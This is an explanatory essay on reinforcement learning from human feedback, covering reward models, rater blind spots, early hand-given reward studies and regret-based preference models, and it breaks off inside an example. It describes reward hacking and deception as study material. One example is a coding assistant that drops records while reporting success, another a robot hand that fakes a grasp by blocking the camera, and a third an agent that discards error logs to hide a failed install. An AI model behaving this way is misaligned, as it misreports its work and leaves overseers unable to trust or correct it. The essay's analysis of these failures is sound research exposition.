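# Learning from preference feedback when raters and model attend to different things

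## How a model learns from comparisons, and what the rater may not see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, a person reads two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. RLHF is useful because it works for goals nobody can write down as a rule. For example, there is no formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers helped more. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised today's version in 2017 (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and it became famous at the end of 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this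 way.

The rater is the person who picks between outputs, either a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A rater's choice depends on what was on the screen, how long the rater spent on it and what the rater cared about. The model's output depends on other things, perhaps a whole code repository or twenty web pages that the rater never opened. Here, a model's "attention" means the information and features that its output depends on, not the neural network component of the same name. When the rater and the model attend to different things, training can reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

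### One comparison

In an invented example, a company runs a nightly job that imports customer records into a database, and the job crashes on some records. An engineer asks a coding assistant to fix it. The assistant can read all the company's code and run commands, and it produces two attempts.

In attempt A, the assistant adds a few lines that catch the error and move on to the next record. In a short, confident closing message, it reports that the job now runs without errors. This is true, but the job also silently drops every record that used to crash it, 212 out of 5,000 in the assistant's own test run. In attempt B, the assistant traces the crash to a date format that the code cannot read, fixes the problem, and imports all 5,000 records. In a longer message, it admits that one old test now fails because whoever wrote the test used the wrong date format.

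A rater compares two responses to the same request, A and B, and picks A. This preference label records only that the rater preferred A to B for that request.

A preference label gives less information than a scalar reward, which is a single number rating an output. If the rater had given A a 6 and B a 5, on a scale where 0 means useless, a trainer would know that the difference was small and that both attempts were decent. With only the label, the trainer can't tell whether A won narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether both were bad. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to September 2026, points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The label also doesn't help anyone compare A with an answer to a different request, since no rater compared the two.

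Some projects do ask raters how strongly they prefer one output to the other. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, with "much better" at each end. But Lambert notes that Anthropic, like others, then trained only on which output the rater preferred. For Llama 2, Meta kept some of the information about strength by requiring a wider gap between the two outputs' scores when raters had stated a stronger preference.

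The label also omits the rater's reason for the choice. A scalar reward would omit it too, but the omission matters more once a model has to generalise from the label. The rater may have chosen A because it was short, because it sounded confident, or because they thought it was the better repair, and the label would be the same in each case.

### Turning labels back into numbers

The second model in the pipeline, the reward model, takes in a request and an output and returns a scalar reward. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that produces one number. To train it on labels they need some assumption that connects numbers to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

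$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for A and B. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B) equal $r_A - r_B$. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that raters choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 90% if it is higher by 2.2.

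Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each label, the developers compute a loss, $-\log P(\text{the observed choice})$, and adjust the reward model to reduce it. If the reward model already scores the winner 2.2 higher, the loss is about 0.11 and the label has little effect on the model. If it scores the winner 2.2 lower, the loss is about 2.3 and the push to correct the scores is nine times as strong.

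The reward model infers the size of a difference between two outputs from how often raters disagree. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is 1; if 90 do, it is 2.2. A typical pair does not have a hundred raters, but the reward model gives similar scores to similar outputs, so a hundred single labels on pairs that differ in the same way can substitute for a hundred labels on one pair. Generalizing across pairs also supplies the reason for a preference, which the labels leave out. Whatever feature best separates winners from losers across the data will raise the score, whether or not any rater would have named it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes the reward as standing for whatever aspects of the response the rater was using, on the kind of outputs that the rater saw.

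Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to the import request changes no predicted choice, because the formula uses only differences between rewards. Each request can have its own arbitrary constant, so the labels also do not determine how rewards compare across requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and denies that it is "an absolute measurement device". People sometimes use it as one anyway. Lambert describes a procedure that scores outputs to many different requests and trains on the highest-scoring ones overall. That ranking depends partly on constants that the labels do not determine.

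The method also assumes that one number per output is enough. If A beats B and B beats C, each with a gap of 1, then A has to beat C with a gap of 2, which means raters choose A over C 88% of the time. If raters in fact prefer C to A, no set of scores fits. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, in general, scores can reproduce the choice rates exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every such loop. Even then, the scores are fixed only up to a constant.

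The formula also treats all the raters as one rater with one set of tastes, and their labels as independent of each other. Lambert doubts that the labels are independent, because a person's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

The assumption that matters most here is about why raters disagree. Under Bradley-Terry, a near-even split means that two outputs are nearly equally good. Xing objects that a comparison can be "hard because close" or "hard because hidden". In a hidden case the difference is large, but it takes effort to find, and so most choices do not reflect it. The import job is like this. The value that Xing wants the labels to measure is what he calls the deliberative reward, the value a rater would assign after taking in everything relevant by the standard the trainer intended. (He adds an attention multiplier for how strongly a true difference in that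 value shows up in a choice; Bradley-Terry is safe if the multiplier is the same for every comparison.)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that raters who take in everything choose the real repair, B, 90% of the time. If half the raters look properly and the other half choose at random, B wins 70% of the comparisons. The reward model then underestimates the gap in reward, at 0.85 instead of 2.2, but still ranks B higher. The main effect of this kind of carelessness is that developers have to pay for more labels.

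The result changes if the raters who do not look properly go by the closing message, and so choose A 90% of the time. If half the raters do this, the split is 50–50 and the reward model scores the two attempts equally. If three quarters do, A wins 70% of the time and the reward model ranks the attempts in the wrong order. More labels of the same sort would only make this wrong estimate more precise. There is good reason to expect errors to lean one way. Xing lists fluency, length, format and confidence as features that raters attend to because they are easy to check, and a model can change all of these surface features without doing the task any better.

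### From scores to a changed model

The last step changes the assistant itself. In this role it goes by the name of the policy, which just means a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training raises the probability of outputs with high reward, and a penalty holds the policy near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

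The first term is the average reward of the outputs $y$ that the policy $\pi$ produces for a request $x$. The second is the drift penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the new policy matches the old one, and it grows fastest when the new policy often produces things that the old one hardly ever did. β is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the further training will go from the starting point for the sake of reward. (Lambert writes β for the weight of the penalty instead, so his large β is a small β here.)

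The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from outputs roughly like those the raters saw. Its scores can be meaningless for very different outputs, and without the penalty the policy will learn to produce nonsense that scores well. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters.

This problem has an exact solution, which makes it easy to see what β does:

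$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula raises or lowers each output's old probability according to its reward. Adding a constant to every reward for the same request changes nothing, so the missing zero point does no harm here. Suppose the assistant used to skip the bad records in 20% of its attempts and repair the cause in the other 80%, and the reward model, following the raters, scores skipping 1 higher than repairing. At β = 1 the assistant ends up skipping about 40% of the time, and at β = 3, 83%. If fully informed raters had supplied the labels, repairing would have scored 2.2 higher than skipping, and skipping would have fallen below 3% even at β = 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

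Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to apply the pressure, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The model produces N outputs and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest, so N rather than β controls how strong the pressure is. According to Lambert, the more expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques. If one attempt in five skips the records and the reward model prefers those attempts, the user gets a fix that skipped the records 20% of the time at N = 1, 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16, even though the individual attempts are no worse.

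Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, using direct preference optimisation. As Xing points out, this method keeps the Bradley-Terry link between choices and rewards, so the worries about labels still apply.

With enough optimisation by any of these routes, the reward keeps rising while the outputs stop improving. This is called over-optimisation, and Lambert considers it unavoidable wherever the target is a learned score. He reports a check from Anthropic's 2022 work, in which the researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a policy against the first reward model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

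This check can catch mistakes a reward model makes about its raters, but not mistakes the raters all share. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of people, so if they all overlooked dropped records, the two reward models would agree and both be wrong.

### Three ways to miss the dropped records

The rater could have picked A for at least three quite different reasons, and Casper and colleagues list the factors behind all three among the problems of RLHF.

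The rater may have had no way to know that 212 records were dropped. The rating screen showed the request, the changed lines of code and the closing message, but it left out the log of the assistant's test run, the only place the count appeared. Even an hour of careful study would not have revealed the number. This is called partial observability, where the rater sees only part of what happened. For the reward model, Casper and colleagues explain, this means that the value of an output is no longer a function of what the rater saw.

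In other cases the log was available, but the rater did not open it. A rater with forty comparisons to finish reads the two messages, sees "runs without errors" next to "one old test now fails", and moves on. Casper and colleagues observe that raters are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. They also describe evaluation as tiring and sometimes distressing.

In the third story, the rater reads in the log that 212 records went missing, understands what that means, and picks A anyway. Maybe this rater thinks a job that never crashes matters more than a few odd records, or simply likes short answers. The trainer wanted complete data, so the two had different priorities, though nothing was hidden and nobody was careless. The same thing happens when an ordinary user rewards an answer for being pleasant to read. That can lead to sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's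 claim when it should correct it. Paid raters work from written instructions, but Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values.

The label is the same in all three stories, so nobody can tell from it which one happened, but they call for different fixes. Showing the log helps only in the first. More time per comparison, or a tool that points to the relevant line, might help the rater who did not look. Neither would change the mind of the rater who looked and still liked A better. That case calls for clearer instructions or different raters, or possibly for the trainer to accept that the rater had a point. Looking for something else is a fault only relative to what the trainer intended, and trainers can be wrong about what users need.

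The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Casper and colleagues remark that a shortage of time or care can have the same effect as partial observability. For example, a rater may have a 40,000-line log on the screen but be unable to make use of it. Other raters look carefully and still can't judge what they see. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perry and colleagues in which people missed security holes introduced by AI coding assistants, though someone with the right training and enough time could have found them. Casper and colleagues class this inability to judge difficult work as a fundamental limit, whereas they think developers can address missing information and simple carelessness within RLHF. Still, it seems most natural to group the inability to judge with not looking, since more effort or better help could in principle close the gap.

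In all of these stories, training rewards a clean closing message. Catching the error and moving on, which drops the record, is an easy way to produce one, so the assistant learns to do both, even if training doesn't reward dropping records in itself.

### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

In its original form, RLHF was nearly all that developers did to turn a raw language model into an assistant. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the usual reference point, used comparisons on about 33,000 requests to fit the reward model and another 31,000 requests to train the policy against it. By 2026, according to Lambert, RLHF is one component among several. For mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. The final stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025,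 combined checkable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests.

Tests can also miss problems, so a checkable reward would not have helped with the import job. Attempt A passes every existing test and attempt B fails one, so a reward based on those tests would have favored A, as the rater did.

AI graders, language models that compare responses in place of people, have taken over much of the rest, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. How the leading laboratories mix the two is not public, but he reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels do about as well. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels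 are consistent but biased, for instance towards long answers or a model's own style. The claim about human labels is open to doubt, because it holds for raters who choose at random but not for raters who all judge by the closing message.

Another development is the rubric, a list of criteria for one request that an AI grader uses to mark each output. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of training feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer. A rubric for the import job could include the criterion "no records are lost", and a grader with access to the log could check it every time. This would help when raters can't see the log or are in a hurry, but only if someone thought to include that criterion.

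But rubrics can still depend on human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports, and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The rest of the training signal does not draw directly on human comparisons. If the people comparing the reports never checked the footnotes, a rubric that ignores footnotes can still earn the full reward for matching their preferences.

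## Game characters trained by hand-given reward

Before comparisons became the usual way to train on human judgement, several research groups had people give rewards directly. A person watched a game character or a robot and sent it a positive or negative number whenever it did something good or bad. This seems to solve one problem with preference labels, since a scalar reward shows how strongly the person approves. The groups could also reuse algorithms built for programmed rewards, such as the points in a video game. But a programmed reward is the same every time the same event occurs, and it refers to something that has already happened, while the numbers people give don't reliably have either property.

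### Rewards aimed at the next move

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie stands in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. The robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a programmed reward of −1.

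The players couldn't control Sophie. They could only drag the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, and click on an object to mark the message as being about that object. The instructions described all these messages as feedback. Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked and then earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie baked alone.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it updates the estimate:

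$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward that just arrived and $s'$ is the new state. The learning rate α was 0.3 and the discount factor γ was 0.75, so a reward one step later counted for three quarters as much. The algorithm credited $r$ to the action Sophie had just taken and ignored which object the player had clicked on. The researchers recorded the clicks only to find out what players meant by them.

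Many players used rewards to mean "do this next". The clearest evidence comes from rewards they gave for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf when Sophie was facing the shelf. An empty bowl there isn't part of a finished step, so the researchers interpreted a reward for it as a suggestion to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. For eight players, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards were for the object Sophie had last used.

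Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf for no reason, and a player sends +1 on the bowl to suggest picking it up next. The algorithm credits the reward to putting the eggs back. If all the estimates start at zero, the estimate for that action rises to 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero.

Players also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some told the researchers they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Players may also have concluded that punishment had no effect, because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

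The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected players to tire and send fewer as the session went on. In interviews, players said they gave more once they saw their feedback was helping. Many also stopped clicking on objects after noticing that it made no difference. So the same action by Sophie could earn a different reward depending on what the player had come to believe about how Sophie learned.

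The study was small, and a software error cut four sessions short, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people. The players also rated their experience with machine learning fairly highly for members of the public. All but one taught Sophie the task, so the mismatch did not make learning impossible.

In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave players a separate way to make suggestions. A player could draw a yellow square around an object, and Sophie would choose at random among the actions involving that object. Ordinary players needed 55% fewer actions to teach the task when they could make suggestions, and an expert who followed a fixed best-case procedure needed 39% fewer. Any hint that narrows the search would produce part of this gain, so the gain doesn't show how much harm the misdirected rewards had done.

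Players also got a separate channel for encouragement, which let them direct a reward at Sophie itself. According to MacQuarrie (2012), who summarises a 2008 journal article on the project, players gave a more even mix of positive and negative rewards once they had this option.

People who punished Sophie were also asking it to undo what it had just done. In a version described in Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), Sophie responded to a negative reward by reversing its last action where it could, for instance by putting down whatever it had picked up. With 97 online players, the average number of failed attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and the number of actions before the first success fell from 209 to 165. The total number of actions fell by less, and that drop could have been due to chance.

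### Letting the trainer see what the character is considering

A player who can't tell what Sophie is about to do has to guess when a suggestion would help. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an earlier paper on the same project, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed using Sophie's gaze to show what Sophie might do next. Before acting, Sophie finds the actions whose estimates are close to the highest and looks at the object of each for one second. Sophie therefore acts after a single glance if only one action qualifies, but looks around for several seconds if five do. The player can see which objects Sophie is considering and how unsure Sophie is.

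Thomaz tested this online by comparing players who could see the gaze with players who had the suggestion channel but no gaze. Players who saw the gaze gave more of their suggestions when Sophie was unsure. The share given when she had three or more options rose from 36% without gaze to 48% with it, and the share given when she had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. These categories overlap because both include choices between exactly three options. Subtracting the overlap, the share rose from 15% to 21% for more than three options and fell from 64% to 52% for fewer than three.

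The gaze experiment is the most direct test in the Sophie studies of whether showing a trainer the learner's attention helps, but it has a confound. Sophie's gaze takes one second per option, so players who saw it also had more time to respond when there were more options, while the wait in the version without gaze was always the same length. Longer pauses alone might have produced some of the shift. The tests were also one-tailed, which makes it easier to reach significance, and they measured when people helped, not whether Sophie learned faster as a result.

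Thomaz ran another experiment with Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face. People taught it the names of three coloured buttons by pointing and speaking, then asked it to switch them all on. For half of the 18 people in the analysis, the robot's gaze followed their pointing, and it shrugged when it didn't understand. For the other half, it looked straight ahead except when it was about to press or point to a button. The first group finished in 105 seconds on average and the second in 176, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

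The gap was much larger in sessions with at least two errors, 112 seconds against 293. Each of those groups had only a handful of people, and the robot's behaviour may have affected who ended up in them. But the videos show a plausible reason for the difference. A person who meant to name the blue button could see that the robot was still looking at the red one, and correct the mistake before it caused trouble. People without this cue had to keep checking, and asked the robot to point to a particular button 6.9 times on average, against 1.4 in the other group.

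### Praise that adds up

Separate channels help with rewards meant to guide future actions, but they don't solve a more basic problem. A standard learner tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, so if a trainer is generous, the learner's best strategy may be to never finish the task.

Suppose a character stands one step from its goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 from the trainer and ends the episode. Walking in a circle nearby earns 0.5 a step, perhaps because the trainer wants to encourage it to keep moving. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth

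$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^2 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-0.9} = 5$$

The learner will therefore circle, even though the trainer gave a higher reward for the step they wanted. At this discount factor, any steady praise above 0.1 a step has the same effect. At Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, circling would still be worth 2. Thomaz and Breazeal gave every state short of the goal a penalty of 0.04 to make Sophie efficient, but that would barely reduce the rewards from a player who praises most steps.

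*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) avoids the problem by not adding rewards up. The learner fits a model of the reward the trainer would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. This amounts to a discount factor of zero. The learner compares 0.5 for another step of the circle with 1 for the goal, and goes to the goal.

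Knox and Stone's TAMER framework treats a human reward as a full judgement of an action, including its long-term consequences. A person who praises a move usually does so because they expect it to lead to a good result, whereas a programmed reward of zero for the same move doesn't indicate whether it will help later. TAMER can therefore ignore future rewards, since adding them up would count the long-term consequences twice.

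In Knox and Stone's test on Tetris, the character learned to clear more than 50 lines a game on average by its third game. They describe this as ten times faster than the best learners that trained without a person, though those learners could play much better after many more games. Learning quickly matters most where mistakes during training have serious consequences. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone give autonomous driving and financial investment as examples.

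TAMER's drawback is that the trainer has to do all of the looking ahead. If a trainer only gives a reward once the cake is in the oven, Q-learning can gradually pass the credit back to earlier steps, while TAMER learns nothing about them. TAMER also can't learn which moves will help later if the trainer can't tell.

### Praise that depends on the learner

TAMER assumes that the trainer's reward for a given action in a given state is roughly fixed. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) and found it false. Whether people gave positive or negative feedback for a decision depended on how the learner was currently behaving. For example, a trainer might praise a mediocre attempt by a beginner but criticize the same attempt by an expert.

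They proposed that human feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does in that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the average value of the learner's own choices in state $s$. Suppose a character is learning to come when called, and staying put is worth 0, coming halfway 5 and coming all the way 10. Early on, the character stays put 80% of the time and comes halfway 20% of the time, so $V$ is 1 and coming halfway has an advantage of +4. Later, it comes all the way 80% of the time and halfway 20% of the time, so $V$ is 9 and coming halfway has an advantage of −4. The same action now gets the opposite feedback, although the trainer's goal has not changed.

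The example also shows why praise would fade. Coming all the way would have an advantage of +9 at the start, but only +1 once the character does it most of the time. An algorithm that treats these numbers as programmed rewards would lower its estimate of the action's value.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is built for feedback of this kind. Many standard algorithms change the policy in proportion to an estimated advantage. COACH uses the person's feedback $f$ in place of that estimate:

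$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In this formula, θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π. Positive feedback makes the action more likely in that state, and negative feedback makes it less likely. The algorithm uses each piece of feedback to improve the policy that the trainer was watching, so the feedback can change afterwards. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if the feedback is an advantage. They also used COACH to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

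Sophie's players do not fit this account very well. Advantage always averages to zero over a learner's own choices, so a trainer who gave pure advantages would give as much negative reward as positive reward in total. Players who send 70% positive rewards could match that only if their negative rewards were much stronger. Advantages should also shrink as the learner improves, but Sophie's players rewarded more often as training went on. These mismatches suggest that advantage is only part of human feedback, though they don't refute the account, since more frequent rewards can still be smaller and the players were also encouraging Sophie and pointing at objects.

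### Comparing clips by regret

Even when raters compare behaviours instead of choosing numbers, the trainer still needs an assumption about what they compare if the behaviour unfolds over many steps. Raters in this kind of RLHF usually watch two short clips, called segments, and pick the better one. The standard method applies the Bradley-Terry model to the sum of the rewards within each clip, known as the partial return.

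Knox, who had co-developed TAMER, and his colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). On their account people compare clips by regret, meaning how much value the behaviour in the clip gave up relative to the best possible behaviour. For a clip in a game without chance events or discounting, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

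where $V^*$ is the total reward that perfect play would collect from a given position. Regret is also minus the sum of the optimal advantages of the actions in the clip. An optimal advantage resembles the advantage in COACH, but it compares an action with the best one available instead of the learner's usual choice. It can therefore never be above zero.

The two models can make very different predictions. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips both start five steps from the goal. In the first, the character takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second, two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that raters will split 50–50. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the character now has to walk seven steps instead of three. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first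 clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips and suggests that readers will prefer the one with lower regret.

This example also shows why a trainer might want raters to judge by regret. If every step gives a reward of -1, all unfinished clips of the same length have the same partial return. Raters who judged strictly by partial return would choose between them at random, and their labels would not show where the goal was.

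Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and payoffs of a small delivery game on a grid, then asked them to compare clips of a vehicle moving through it. The researchers had set the payoffs, so they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret. Regret predicted participants' choices better than partial return did. When the researchers learned a reward function from those choices, it also led to better play if they assumed people chose by regret rather than by partial return.

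This is decent evidence that raters look beyond what happens in the clip to where it leaves the character. But it comes from a simple game whose payoffs the participants had studied, and Knox and colleagues left using the regret model with deep learning to future work. Calculating regret also requires knowing what perfect play would achieve from any position. People can estimate that on a small grid, but in a hard task a rater can only guess which half-finished attempt will work out, and may guess wrong.

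*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that if people judge by regret, trainers who assume partial return have been learning an approximation of the optimal advantage rather than a reward. Using this approximation as a reward does surprisingly little harm, as long as the trainer avoids the loop problem described earlier.

In a simple example, the character is one step from its goal. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Stepping to the goal is the best action, so its optimal advantage is 0. A step that leaves the character where it was has an optimal advantage of −0.1. With these advantages as rewards, the character goes to the goal. But comparisons between clips of equal length determine only the differences between rewards, so the learned rewards could just as well be 0.5 and 0.4. The discounted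 total is then 0.5 for finishing, or 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4 for wasting time forever.

The missing zero point does no harm when a model gives one answer per request, but here the learner can collect the constant on every step. One remedy in the paper is to have the training clips include the time after an episode ends, with its reward fixed at zero, so that the comparisons determine the zero point. The simpler remedy is to treat the learned numbers as advantages and always take the action with the highest one, as TAMER does with human reward. The character then finishes whatever the constant is, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4.

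### Training raters to fit the formula

All of these proposals change the algorithm to suit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to change how people give preferences, so that those preferences match the formula the algorithm assumes. The aim is to influence how people turn their goals into a choice between clips without changing the goals themselves.

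The researchers tested three ways to make raters' choices fit a target formula, based on either partial return or regret. In the first study, they showed raters the quantity the formula uses, such as the regret of each clip. Choices fit the formula better, but this method requires knowing the true reward, and a trainer who knew that would not need raters, so the researchers present it as a proof of concept. In the second, they trained people to follow a particular formula before collecting their preferences, which is more practical because the training can use a task with known rewards. In the third, they only reworded the question raters answered. This also moved choices towards the target formula, but the effect was significant only for some combinations of formula and setting.

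Sophie's players had already adapted to their learner without any training, by giving up on messages that had no effect. Deliberate training could make such adaptation faster and more consistent. But training raters to fit the formula better is only useful if the formula is good. In the walking example above, raters trained to judge strictly by partial return would be worse teachers than untrained raters. Training also can't give raters facts that a clip leaves out.

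For most chatbots, the choice between partial return and regret makes little difference. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out that RLHF for language models mostly treats each answer as a single decision. The regret of an answer is then the reward of the best possible answer minus its own reward. The best possible reward is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels, and the two formulas predict the same choices. The formulas differ when raters judge part of a longer task, such as the first ten commands of a coding assistant's attempted repair. A rater may then prefer the attempt that looks closer to finishing, even if it has achieved less so far.

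## A robot hand and a software installer judged from a partial view

A clip can also mislead raters about the events it shows. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat image, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it.

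Training began with random movements. If the hand happened to block the view in some early clips and raters preferred those clips, the policy would learn to return the hand to that position. This could happen without the robot having any information that someone was watching. Blocking the view was presumably also easier to learn than holding an object.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth more easily. This fixed the problem without changing the training method, but someone had to notice the trick first. OpenAI doesn't report how many raters were fooled or how often, so the episode is good evidence that this can happen but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

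### What the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled such mistakes mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a task is a sequence of states. A state is everything true of the environment at one moment, including, for example, which software a computer has. Each state has a true reward, and the rewards along a sequence $s$ add up to its return $G(s)$, which is how much the rater would value the sequence if they knew all of it. The policy has access to the states, but the rater sees only observations, such as lines in a log, and different states can produce the same observation.

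The rater has to guess the rest. After seeing the observations $o$, the rater gives each possible sequence $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o)$, and values the observations at the average return under that belief. If a sequence $s$ always produces the observations $O(s)$, it looks to the rater as if it were worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between two logs as in the Bradley-Terry model, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of the reward. Ordinary RLHF does not account for the raters' guessing and treats each choice as a judgement of the events themselves. With unlimited labels, it therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant and trains the policy to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over everything the policy does. The trainer wanted the policy to maximise $J$, the average of the true return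 $G$. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define a sequence's overestimation error, $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, as how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error, $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$, as how much worse it looks. Averaging these errors over the sequences a policy $\pi$ produces gives $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$.

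They then define two ways for a policy to go wrong compared with a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher $E^+$ than the reference policy, and it looks better to the rater (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$).
- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower $E^-$ than the reference policy, but it is truly worse (lower $J$).

The robot hand is a natural example of deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed, but with no planning done.

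The paper's main theorem is that ordinary RLHF must produce at least one of these failures if the same events always produce the same observations, a truly best policy does not look best to the rater, and RLHF has found a policy that looks best but is not truly best. The theorem applies to any such pair of policies.

The reason is short. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals the difference between the two errors:

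$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

The policy from RLHF looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so either $E^+$ is higher or $E^-$ is lower than for the best policy. A higher $E^+$ means deceptive inflation, because the policy also looks better. A lower $E^-$ means overjustification, because the policy is also worse.

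None of this requires the policy to intend anything. Lang and colleagues count a policy as deceptive if training for high ratings makes it systematically cause false beliefs, whether or not it represents the rater. Some readers will find this use of the word too broad, but the theorem does not depend on what the behavior is called.

### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers on a computer. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a software package that needs those drivers) with normal logging, or try to install it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. The rater reads only the log. If the agent discards the error messages and the installation fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

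Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further amount, which is 1 in most of the paper's experiments. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

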